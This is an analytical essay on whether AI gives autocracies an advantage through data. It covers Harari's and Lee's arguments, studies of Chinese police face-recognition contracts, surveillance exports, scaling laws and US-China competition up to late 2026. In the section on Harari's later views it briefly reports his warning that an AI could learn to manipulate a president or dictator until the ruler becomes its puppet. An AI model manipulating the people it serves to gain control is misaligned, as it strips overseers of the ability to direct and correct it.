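# The authoritarian data advantage thesis: does AI favor autocracies?

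## What does the thesis claim, and who made it?

The authoritarian data advantage thesis holds that autocracies gain a decisive edge in artificial intelligence (AI) because they can collect and pool more data about people than democracies can. It took shape in 2017 and 2018, just as China's government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two writers did most to spread it. Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, argued that AI might erase the practical advantages of democracy. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and Beijing venture capitalist who had run Google's China business, argued that China's wealth of data would help it match or overtake the United States. Public debate soon merged the two arguments. Schneier on Security's *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019) describes the version then conventional among American foreign policy experts, in which China, an "unrestrained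 surveillance state", gets more powerful AI by feeding its systems the data it collects, while Western countries hold back out of concern for privacy.

That story combines three claims that need different evidence. The innovation claim is that more data gives an autocracy's AI industry better technology. The governance claim is that AI lets a centralized state process information at least as well as a society with free markets and open debate. The control claim is that AI helps rulers watch their citizens and suppress dissent. Most of the evidence on all three comes from China, a very large autocracy with a very large technology industry, so the findings may not apply to autocracies in general.

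### Why more data seemed to mean better AI

In traditional programming, a programmer writes a rule, such as lending to applicants whose income exceeds some threshold. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples, called training data. These might be a million past loans, each with the facts the lender had about the borrower and a record of whether the borrower repaid. The system starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its first predictions are poor. It makes a prediction for an example, compares it with what happened, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the formula can predict repayment for borrowers who were not in the training data.

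Nobody has to specify for the system which facts matter. Lee's favorite example, which came up at *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a Council on Foreign Relations event for his 2018 book, is that the battery level of an applicant's phone correlates slightly with repayment. A correlation that weak is lost in the noise of a few hundred loans and shows up only in a very large number of them, which is the basic reason more data helps. But the returns diminish. In the simplest statistical case, the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data.

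Around 2018 there was good reason to stress the gains from more data. Deep learning, a method that passes data through many layers of adjustable calculations, had produced sudden progress in recognizing faces and speech. It needed huge numbers of examples, and the internet supplied them, since every click on a search result or a product could be used for training. A prominent example of this approach was ImageNet, a vast collection of pictures built for training AI. The journalist Zhao (2025) recalls visiting the scientist behind it at Stanford in 2017 and learning of a new idea, that the size of a dataset determines how intelligent a system becomes.

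Lee said that this kind of deep learning works only in a single domain, a condition that later retellings often dropped. Loan records, for example, can train a system to judge loans but not to steer a car.

### Harari's argument

Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, makes an argument about political systems, with the AI industry hardly in view. It runs in four steps:

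1. Democracy and dictatorship are rival ways of processing information, as well as rival ethical systems. Democracy spreads information and decisions over many people and institutions, and dictatorship concentrates them in one place.
2. With 20th-century technology, concentration was inefficient. Nobody at the center could process everything fast enough to decide well, which is one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one.
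3. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and machine learning works better the more information it has.
4. The old handicap of dictatorships, their urge to concentrate everything, may therefore become "their decisive advantage in the 21st century".

This is the governance claim, and it depends mostly on the third step. Harari supports that step by arguing that a database with all the information on a billion people, compiled without regard for privacy, will yield much better algorithms than one that respects privacy and holds partial information on a million. Privacy law might explain why the second database is less complete, but the form of government has nothing to do with why it covers a thousandth as many people.

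Harari's example in the essay is an authoritarian government that makes DNA sequencing compulsory for everyone and pools the results with the whole population's medical records. He argues that it would gain a large lead in genetics and medicine over societies that keep such records strictly private. This is plausible, but it illustrates the innovation claim, and the essay does not explain how better genetics would lead to a better-run economy. Compulsion may also be unnecessary. Lee, who has survived cancer, told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that he would happily donate all his medical records.

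Elsewhere the same essay describes AlphaZero, a Google program that learned chess in four hours by playing against itself and then went unbeaten in a hundred games against a champion program. AlphaZero used no human games, so a stockpile of data about people would not have helped it. Chess is a special case because a program can determine from the rules alone whether it has won, but the example still shows that step three does not hold for every kind of machine learning. The argument also depends on the information that reaches the center being true, an assumption the political scientist Henry Farrell has since attacked.

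Harari also makes the control claim, and more vividly. He calls the West Bank under Israeli occupation a working prototype of total surveillance, and imagines a North Korea in which a biometric bracelet detects a citizen's anger at a picture of the leader. The first example involves Israel, which he counts among the democracies. He intends the essay as a warning, and proposes keeping data from concentrating in too few hands and finding ways to keep distributed processing more efficient than centralized processing.

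### Lee's argument

Lee approached the question as an investor. He first set out the data argument in a co-authored paper, which Axios' *New paper* (2017) reported that December, and then expanded it in *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*. As Pressman and Chandler (2018) summarize the book in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, AI has moved from an "Age of Discovery", when brilliant researchers decided who led, to an "Age of Implementation", when competent engineers apply a known method to one industry after another and access to data matters most. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee said that to improve your AI you should get more data, if you can, rather than hire three brilliant scientists. He conceded that the United States had ten times as many of the very top experts, but thought this mattered less than it used to.

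In a widely quoted line from the book, Lee writes that if data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia" (quoted in a later Wire China profile of Lee).

In a September 2018 speech reported by Gao and Wu (2018) in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*, Lee said that China had dozens of times as much data as the United States in mobile payments, meal delivery and shared bicycles. In New York he gave a lower estimate of about ten times as much data, because Chinese apps had three to four times as many users, each generating three to four times as much data by doing everything by phone. Lee showed no working for either figure. By the square-root rule, ten times the data would cut a model's statistical uncertainty to roughly a third, which is a real gain but much less than tenfold.

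These records belong to the companies that run the apps. Police cameras play little part in Lee's argument. In the McKinsey Global Institute interview *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, he lists "perception AI", which uses cameras and sensors, as one of four types of AI, and his examples are shops that recognize returning customers and schools that count attendance. He expected China to lead in perception AI because its citizens would more readily trade privacy for convenience and security. In business AI, which banks and insurers use, he gave the United States a lead of perhaps five years or more because, despite China's large population, most of its business data was not yet digitized or structured.

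The state has a role in Lee's account, since cities subsidize AI companies and the central government lets new technology launch first and corrects its course later. But the data advantage itself comes from market size and phone habits, and Fortune (2018) listed population first among the strengths he saw. If Lee was right, a democracy with as many people doing as much on their phones would have the same advantage, and India is the obvious candidate.

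Lee had a stake in his forecast, because his firm invested mostly in China and AI was its largest field. The forecast also assumed that no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning was coming. Lee acknowledged in New York that this assumption "may very well be wrong", and said that if it was, the United States would probably lead.

### The surveillance version

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, is largely responsible for the version of the thesis that does rest on surveillance. He presented it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (August 2020). Allison and Schmidt repeat much of Lee's argument, including the oil comparison, the payment apps and the distinction between implementation and breakthroughs, but add that the Chinese state also supplies data. They write that while San Francisco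 was banning face recognition, the Chinese Communist Party gave the country's top four face-recognition firms access to its database of more than 1.4 billion citizen photos. They say the United States had essentially conceded the race in this field out of concern for privacy.

This mechanism does depend on regime type, because a government holds data that no private firm could gather and shares them with firms it favors. The numbers cited for it are less reliable, such as an unnamed venture capitalist's estimate, quoted by Allison and Schmidt, that Chinese face-recognition firms had a million times more images than their American counterparts. If the Chinese firms had the 1.4 billion images in the police database, the American firms would have had only 1,400, yet any researcher could download far larger collections of face photographs for free. Either the Chinese firms had far more images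 than the police database held, or the estimate was exaggerated. The essay also cites market values and contest results, but these don't show whether access to government data improved the firms' products.

Allison and Schmidt also make the other two claims in their Belfer Center essay. They argue that AI could give the Party a model of governance superior to "today's dysfunctional democracies", and Schmidt suggests that a Soviet Union with Amazon's command of data might well have won the Cold War. The two also call AI "a powerful tool for autocratic control". They meant the essay as a warning and thought the United States could still win.

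### Who holds which claim

| | Innovation claim | Governance claim | Control claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harari, 2018 | Yes, with medicine as the example | Yes, as a possibility; this is the core of the essay | Yes |
| Lee, 2018 | Yes for China, because of its market and phone use | No; suggests only that a strong government may cope better with crises such as mass job loss | Takes no position |
| Allison and Schmidt, 2020 | Yes, partly because of state surveillance | Yes, as a possibility | Yes |

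Lee was consistently silent on control, perhaps deliberately. When an audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations asked whether AI would increase the power of the state, he said he did not know. When asked about repression in China, he replied that no government consulted him.

Iran shows that one of these claims can be true of a country while another is false. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his later work, Harari describes how the Iranian regime enforces its hijab law. Face-recognition cameras identify a woman driving without a hijab, and the authorities may confiscate her car. By his account, the control claim is true of Iran. The innovation claim is not, because Iran is far from leading the AI industry, and a government can buy cameras and software that it could not have invented. The case doesn't support the governance claim either,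 since detecting uncovered heads is much easier than running an economy.

### What Harari and Lee have said since

Harari revised half of his argument in *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks. He kept the claim about governance, telling Spotmedia that human officials at the center of the Soviet system could not analyze all the information efficiently, and that replacing them with AI "might make Soviet-style centralized networks superior". But he no longer assumes that AI will stay obedient. In 2018 he had written that AI was to be feared because it would "probably always obey its human masters". Now he warns that a dictator who hands too much power to AI may become its puppet. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, whereas in an autocracy it would need to win over only "a single paranoid individual".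 In an undated talk, Harari added that the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top.

This is a smaller retreat than it may sound, because the new danger is to the dictator personally. A regime could process information superbly even if its ruler lost control of the machine doing it. *Nexus* does give democracy a further strength, in the legislatures, courts, press and universities that keep one another in check. Barcelona City Council's *Nexus*, a review of the book, calls these self-correcting mechanisms.

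Lee has kept the principle but talked less and less about the national advantage. "I certainly stand by the point that data is the new oil," he told a former colleague, Evdaimon (2023), in an article named after his book, *AI Superpowers*. He said China still had a large number of users who spent long hours on mobile apps, but its internet giants could no longer do whatever they wanted. He pointed to a new privacy law and to regulators who stopped the big platforms from taking over smaller rivals. The Chinese state was restricting its companies' use of data, which is hard to reconcile with the popular picture of an autocracy that lets data flow freely. Lee still thought health data was easier to gather in China.

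By January 2025, The Wire China was reporting that the world Lee foresaw had not yet arrived. VentureBeat reported that in a talk that October, Lee expected China to lead in consumer apps and robotics because of its tenacious product teams, cheap supply chains and willing investors, and the United States to keep its lead in research and in selling AI to businesses. Data was not among his reasons, though he still considers it important to AI. When he launched a new book in the summer of 2026, he compared AI with humans rather than one country with another, and said AI will have the upper hand in every field that involves data, according to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026).

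## Does surveillance data help a country's AI firms?

Allison and Schmidt offered no evidence that government data had improved the products of China's face-recognition firms. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman later found some in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022). After winning their first police contract, Chinese face-recognition firms released more commercial software if the contract came from a place with many surveillance cameras than if it came from a place with few. This is the strongest evidence for the innovation claim, although the extra output was modest and all the firms were Chinese.

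### How police video becomes a commercial product

A Chinese police department can hire a private firm to build software that searches its camera footage. The firm then gets access to the footage, and possibly to photographs labeled with names. Street video is especially useful for training such software because it shows the same face many times from different angles. One contract from Heilongjiang province, signed in August 2018, required a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images.

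The firm might use this video to train an algorithm that follows a face from one camera to the next. Following a suspect across a city is much the same task as following a shopper through a store, so the firm can adapt the algorithm for retailers. It may be able to do this even if the law or its contract bars it from reusing the video itself. A founder of a leading Chinese AI firm said in 2019 that government data were "the biggest source of data for AI firms like us".

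A police contract could also reduce a firm's commercial output. The firm can use the same data for both police and commercial products, but engineers working on the police system have less time for the commercial ones. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

### How the study isolates the effect of data

Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make face-recognition AI. They searched a Ministry of Finance database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 public security contracts involving at least one of these firms. To measure innovation, they counted the new programs and major upgrades that Chinese firms must register with another ministry. They sorted this software by intended customer (commercial, government or unclear) using a text classifier trained on 13,000 hand-labeled products.

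The authors could not observe how much video each firm received, so they estimated it from the number of cameras. For each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, they divided the number of high-resolution cameras that government units had bought by the population. They call a contract data-rich if the prefecture had more cameras per person than the median when it awarded the contract, and data-scarce if it had fewer.

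Comparing firms before and after a contract would not be enough, because a government contract also brings money, prestige and political connections. But a contract from a prefecture with few cameras brings those things too. The authors therefore compared two changes:

effect of extra data = (change in output after a data-rich contract) − (change in output after a data-scarce contract)

If the other benefits are equally large in both groups, they cancel out. The calculation also removes permanent differences between firms and anything that affected the whole industry at once, such as a new national subsidy. It uses only each firm's first contract, because later ones depend partly on how well the firm did with the first.

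### What the firms produced

Three years after a data-rich contract, firms had registered about 1.9 more commercial products than they would have after a data-scarce one, a difference equal to 20.2% of the pre-contract level. They had also registered 2.9 more government products, a reported increase of 51.9%, so the commercial gain did not displace police work.

| Estimated rise in products over three years | After a data-scarce contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
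|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

Firms' commercial output also rose after data-scarce contracts, those in prefectures with few cameras. The rise was about 5.8 products, three-quarters of the rise after a data-rich contract. Police data may have contributed to some of these products, because even these prefectures have some cameras. Others may reflect money, connections or growth that would have happened anyway, and the study can't separate these causes.

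The estimate of 1.9 products is fairly imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9. The difference also fluctuated over time. It fell from about 1.0 after one year to 0.5 after eighteen months, then rose to 1.9 after three years.

### Did better firms win the data-rich contracts?

On average, firms with data-rich contracts were about two and a half years older than those with data-scarce ones, had more capital ($35 million against $20 million) and had already produced more software. Data-rich contracts also attracted more bidders and lower bids. This suggests that firms valued the data, but the larger number of bidders also gave the police more firms to choose from.

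The method compares each firm with its own past, so differences in initial size do not bias the result. The result could still be biased if the firms that won data-rich contracts were already growing faster, but the study found no sign of this in the two years before the contract. The result also held when the analysis allowed for different growth paths according to firms' age, capital, funding and earlier output.

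They tested the other benefits of a contract as well:

- **Money and markets:** they controlled for the value of the contract and the income of the prefecture.
- **Connections:** they dropped contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and separately those that firms had signed in their home province.
- **Prestige:** they looked only at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract through another subsidiary, so that a new contract revealed less about the firm's quality.

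None of this removed the effect, so favoritism toward well-connected firms is an unlikely explanation. The authors acknowledge, though, that they can't control for every change inside a firm. For example, a police department might have noticed that a firm's technology was about to improve.

Another weakness is that nobody observed firms receiving the data. Harvard Magazine's article about the study, *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), describes contracts that "presumably" came with access to local video. Police with many cameras may also have set harder tasks, from which firms learned more. The authors controlled for the tasks described in the contracts, but a contract's wording is only a rough guide to how hard the work was.

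### How much this supports the thesis

A count of registered software does not show how good the software is or whether anyone bought it. It is still a meaningful measure, because firms with more products had higher market values and the result held when the authors counted only major releases. Sorting products by customer is harder, and the model that did it had a median accuracy of 72%, so it may have labeled some police software as commercial and inflated the commercial result. The authors set the model cautiously to try to prevent this, and stricter thresholds did not change their findings.

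The bigger limitation for the thesis is that the study compares Chinese firms only with one another. It can show that police video helps a Chinese firm, but not that China's firms outperform those of democracies or that autocracies in general do better. Face recognition is also an unusually favorable case because it needs vast numbers of images of faces, which police cameras provide, whereas large language models learn mainly from text. The study only raises the question of whether surveillance states might have an advantage in AI innovation.

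The mechanism requires only that a government hold data firms cannot easily get elsewhere and give some firms access to it, so it can also operate in a democracy. Beraja and colleagues point to Britain's National Health Service, which signed a contract with Amazon for AI medical services that depend on patient data. Democracies buy surveillance technology too. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes face-recognition vans used by 13 British police forces and license-plate cameras made by the American company Flock Safety. An autocracy may collect more surveillance data and face fewer legal obstacles to sharing it, but Beraja and colleagues did not measure how much difference that makes.

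### Do repression and innovation reinforce each other?

In *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023), the same economists and Andrew Kao examined the political motive behind the contracts. They tested for a cycle in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the AI suppresses later unrest, and the purchases help the suppliers innovate. They combined the contract and software records with 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, which included protests, public demands and threats recorded in a database of worldwide news reports.

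The researchers found that unrest led police to buy more face-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, police purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher before the unrest. Because something else, such as an economic shock, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, the researchers also looked at unrest they could attribute to the weather. Local weather affects whether people in a prefecture protest when there are protests elsewhere in China. Using only the unrest attributed to weather, they found a larger effect, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

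It is harder to test whether the AI then reduces unrest, because places with more unrest buy more of it. "AI-tocracy" instead examines weather that favors protest, and finds that it produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. An extra standard deviation of accumulated AI purchases reduced the effect of such weather by a quarter. An equivalent increase in a combined measure of AI and cameras reduced it by more than half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, which makes it less likely that the result arises simply because technologically advanced local governments have fewer protests.

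This is direct but not conclusive evidence for the control claim. In two of the four versions of the test, the result for AI alone is significant only at the lenient 10% level. The weather method works only in combination with unrest elsewhere, because weather alone did not strongly predict local unrest. News reports may miss incidents that the authorities censor, though the results were similar for all three types of incident, which differ in political sensitivity.

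More recent work questions how long this kind of control lasts and how accurate the information behind it is. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance has less effect on compliance in China as people get used to being watched. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that a fearful population gives AI misleading signals.

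Firms whose first police contract followed a quarter of above-median unrest produced about 10 more products over two years, an increase of 48.6%. About five of those were commercial. Contracts that followed unrest did not lead to less commercial software than other police contracts, so a political motive does not seem to have diverted firms from ordinary customers.

Beraja and colleagues tested whether the police contracts themselves mattered by comparing these firms with others whose first contract came from a non-police agency in a place with similar unrest. The police suppliers were still ahead by 9.8 products. Adjusting for firm size and contract value reduced the lead to 4.0, which was no longer statistically significant. A version using unrest predicted from the weather gave a similar lead of 4.1, which was significant.

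The paper argues that adjusting for contract value removes too much of the effect, because money is one of the ways repression can stimulate innovation. That is reasonable if the question is whether police spending helps AI firms. But the data advantage thesis depends on whether the help comes from data, and the smaller adjusted estimate suggests that much of it may come from larger budgets and stronger firms rather than data.

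Beraja and colleagues also caution against concluding that China's AI innovation comes mainly from repression, or that its political stability comes mainly from AI. They found no sign that the contracts harmed other face-recognition firms. But they could not tell whether the boom in face recognition took talent and investment away from other kinds of AI, which would reduce the benefit to the country as a whole.

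### What surveillance exports show

Exports allow a comparison between countries. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

China is a large exporter in general, so the study also compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. It measured whether a country sold a given technology to a given partner at all. After adjustment for distance and the size of the economies, China was about as likely as the rest of the world to export those other technologies. In surveillance AI, its likelihood relative to the rest of the world was 47 percentage points higher than in the other fields. The United States had the second-strongest specialization, more than 10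 points behind, so a democracy can evidently do well in this market too.

Relative to its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, while mature democracies were not. But mature democracies, which are generally richer, made more deals to import surveillance AI overall, averaging 18.2 each, against 8.5 for the other countries.

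Beraja and colleagues found that imports of Chinese surveillance technology during periods of unrest coincided with a decline in election quality. They don't claim that the technology caused the decline, since a government becoming more repressive might both buy surveillance systems and weaken elections.

The exports also don't show how much of China's success comes from data. The authors cite police data as one source, along with subsidies and heavy demand from the Chinese government. Price may matter to foreign buyers too, but the authors know the value of only about 5% of the deals. Some American companies, including Microsoft and IBM, restricted their sales, but China's exports already tilted toward autocracies before the first of these restrictions in 2018.

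On quality, *AI-tocracy* cites a ranking by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests the accuracy of face-recognition algorithms. Chinese firms held the top four places, but firms from outside China and Russia held five of the top ten. Even in the field most favorable to the thesis, then, firms without China's police data could still compete with Chinese firms.

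## Does having more data put a country ahead in AI?

Police video helped Chinese face-recognition firms, as Beraja and colleagues found, but a country needs more than one strong product to lead in AI. Data helps mainly with the task it describes, a limit that Kai-Fu Lee himself acknowledged. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology quotes Jason Matheny, its director at the time, as saying that data is not "a general-purpose resource". Data is often compared with oil, but oil is more versatile, since refiners can turn the same barrel into fuel for trucks, ships or power stations. Training also doesn't use data up, so anyone else with a copy can train on it too.

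### How China and the United States compared

*Much Ado About Data* (2019), by Matt Sheehan of the think tank MacroPolo, compared US and Chinese data on five dimensions. The table lists his verdicts, including the tie on quantity reported in the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*

| Dimension | Meaning | Leader in 2019 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many users supply data | Tie | China had more users at home, American firms had more abroad |
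| Depth | How much of each user's life the data covers | China | City dwellers did far more of their daily business by phone |
| Quality | How accurate and well organized the data is | United States | Its records were more reliable, and more of them were digital |
| Diversity | How varied the people in the data are | United States | It had a mixed population and users all over the world |
| Access | How easily developers can get data from public spaces | China | Cities and police shared camera data with private firms |

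Sheehan found a tie on quantity, while Lee estimated that China had about ten times as much data, because they counted different things. Lee counted records inside each country, and Sheehan counted the users of each country's companies. WeChat, China's main messaging app, had 1.1 billion users, almost all of them Chinese, and Facebook had 2.3 billion. Much of what Lee called quantity falls under depth in Sheehan's scheme, and Sheehan agreed that China was ahead on depth.

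The diversity of data matters because an AI system may fail on cases unlike those it was trained on. Sheehan gives the example of a face-recognition algorithm trained on a billion Chinese faces, which may struggle in Ethiopia or Norway. He also thought diversity could be a Chinese strength, because Chinese firms had detailed data on the habits of both rich Shanghai residents and poor farmers in Guizhou, which might help them in other emerging markets.

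Of the dimensions Sheehan compared, only access has much to do with autocracy, and he thought people overrated it. Many of China's cameras had no AI, and even those that did often could not store their data properly or combine it with other systems. He described his verdicts as relatively subjective and didn't weight the dimensions, so the fact that each country led on two and they tied on one doesn't mean they were even overall.

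China's government can demand data from private companies, but CSET's paper *Messier than Oil* concluded that this was unlikely to give China an advantage in military operations. Military systems need data from the environments where they will operate, and shopping records are of little use for teaching a system to recognize a camouflaged vehicle from a drone. The country that first has the relevant data stored, cleaned, labeled and ready for training gains an edge in a given application. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026), published in an American military journal, similarly attributes the advantage to the whole process of collecting data, building models and getting them into use.

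### How heavily would data have to count?

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated each country's share of the world total for four inputs to AI and averaged the four shares.

| Share of world total, % | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
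| Commercial AI sector | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | 17 | 33 |

China led only in data. Ding reported that data would need over four times the weight of each other input for the two countries to score equally, but his figures give a little over five times. Someone who thinks data matters that much can still believe that China was ahead in 2018, but that is a strong assumption.

The index is crude, as Ding says. His only measure of data is the number of mobile users in each country, which leaves out foreigners who use American apps. A measure based on mobile payments would have favored China far more.

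Ding also describes China's data as a closed pool. By blocking Facebook and Google, the government reserved the home market for Chinese companies and gave them exclusive use of its data. The same policy makes it harder to combine Chinese data with data from abroad. If other countries share data across borders, they may have the larger pool. Censorship therefore limits the quantity and diversity of the data Chinese companies can use, even if the Chinese data is all accurate.

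### A stronger version of the authoritarian advantage

Tim Hwang takes the thesis more seriously in *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (CSET, 2020). He accepts that autocracies may not hold more data in total, but argues that they can get data more easily because they already have surveillance systems and lack strong privacy laws. He adds that they can impose a new system on the public and use the resulting data to improve it, and that they have a stronger motive to invest because AI helps them stay in power.

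Unlike Lee's argument, this one is about autocracy and doesn't depend on a large population. But it still concerns only one input to AI, data. Hwang lists computing power, algorithms and talent as the others, and a small autocracy with excellent surveillance may lack all three. His main example is face recognition, the field where the thesis was already strongest. He also warns that some surveillance projects have disappointed and that bureaucratic politics can waste good technology.

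Hwang proposes that democracies fund methods that need less real-world data. Some of these methods learn from a handful of examples, while others generate their own data. For example, a simulated robot arm can practice picking up virtual objects until a real arm can use what it has learned. Many of these methods use more compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) in place of real-world data, so a country with plenty of chips can partly make up for a data shortage.

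### What four times as much text buys

Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language, made it possible to measure the value of extra data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind, varying the size of the model and the amount of text. They summarized the results in a formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they built with it:

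loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens it was trained on, and A and B are constants. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data.

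Quadrupling the data, D, multiplies the last term by 4^−0.28, or about 0.68, and leaves the other two terms unchanged. This removes about a third of the error due to limited data, compared with half under the square-root rule for simple statistics.

Hoffmann and colleagues slightly underestimated the value of data. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart and estimated a data exponent of about 0.37. With that exponent, quadrupling the data shrinks the data term by about 40%. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting procedure had stopped too early.

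The revised formula also shows how small the data term had become. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, it predicts a loss of about 1.974:

- 1.817 that no model could avoid
- 0.082 from the model's limited size
- 0.075 from limited data

Four times as much text would lower the last figure to about 0.045, cutting the avoidable error by about a fifth. That gain is worthwhile, because small differences in loss can matter in practice, but it is far smaller than the fourfold increase in text.

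Training a model of the same size on four times as much text takes about four times the computation. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best way to use more computation is to expand the model and the data in equal proportion. Making the best use of four times the text therefore requires a model four times as large, and training it takes about sixteen times the computation. A country with more text but no more chips could not take full advantage of the extra text.

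*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's basic advice on balancing model size and training data held up. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the advice only minimizes loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than it recommends, because small models are cheaper to run.

The exponent also describes text, and it may be different for camera footage. *Predict before you train* (2026) had to estimate the formula's constants again to use it for particle collisions.

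### Why language models weakened the data advantage

The Chinchilla result suggested that data mattered more than previously thought. With the same computation, Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had trained on less than a quarter as much text. But that text came from web pages, books, news articles, computer code and Wikipedia. Having a billion phone users or a national camera network was little help in collecting it, and labs in many countries could gather most of the same material.

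Developers then train models further to solve science problems and write code, among other things (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Models can generate much of the practice material for this stage themselves. A model can attempt a programming problem many times, and a computer can check which attempts work. Sheehan anticipated something like this in 2019, when he wrote that systems able to generate their own data could make user data less valuable and chips and researchers more valuable.

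Better algorithms have also mattered a great deal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that they account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated.

Chips still matter, because researchers need them to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling research compute speeds up progress by about 37% with no additional researchers. The exponents are rough guesses, but a lab short of chips will probably also improve its algorithms more slowly.

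### Does innovation depend on freedom?

Another objection to the thesis, already common by 2020, is that leadership in AI depends on radical innovation, which autocracies are bad at. A state can plan imitation because it knows what it wants to copy, but it can't plan discoveries the same way, since they tend to come from many people trying different things, including things the authorities dislike. The Soviet Union and Japan both grew quickly by adopting existing technology, but neither overtook the United States.

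On this view, plentiful data could even hurt China. Early AI systems needed far more examples than a person does, and the next breakthrough might be a method that learns from fewer. Companies with plenty of data would have little reason to look for one.

The historical evidence is weaker than it seems. Japan was a democracy with a free press, so its failure to overtake the United States suggests that something besides censorship holds countries back. Critics of China's record pointed out that none of the hundred most cited patents since 2003 was Chinese, but patents take years to collect citations, so this measure favors countries that were already ahead.

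The prediction about data efficiency also looked wrong at first, since language models improved by training on much more text. The argument was more accurate about where progress would happen, because American companies led the new field. Chinese companies have since shown some originality under pressure. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Beijing company Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

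### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The strongest public models are American. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the American leaders by some months. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that these Chinese models are gaining users abroad. One of them, Kimi K3 from the Chinese startup Moonshot, attracted attention for approaching the performance of the leading American systems with comparatively little compute, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026).

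How Moonshot did it is in dispute. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that an American official said the company had used banned Nvidia chips and trained on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, may widen the gap. It requires licenses for Chinese companies' large-scale use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost overseas access completely. Z.AI's next flagship model is late, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation.

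That second delay is, in a sense, a shortage of answers generated by American models, a kind of data that domestic surveillance would not supply.

### How the forecasts turned out

In 2018, Lee said that China's AI could become more sophisticated than that of the United States in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*. China had not passed the United States by 2020, and at the frontier it still hasn't. But Lee had said only that this could happen. He had also said that the United States would probably lead if there were another breakthrough on the scale of deep learning, and language models were arguably that breakthrough.

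Critics of the thesis erred in the other direction, by overestimating how much censorship would hurt Chinese AI. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Stephen Roach argued that language models benefit from the free flow of ideas, which left China's leaders with a dilemma. Chinese models are still behind, but only by months, and they lead the open-weight field, so any handicap from censorship has been smaller than his argument suggested. American safeguards against distillation are also a more direct cause of at least part of the delay at Z.AI. Distillation may even have helped Chinese developers get around the effects of censorship, by letting their models learn from models trained on less censored text.

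### The best case for the thesis today

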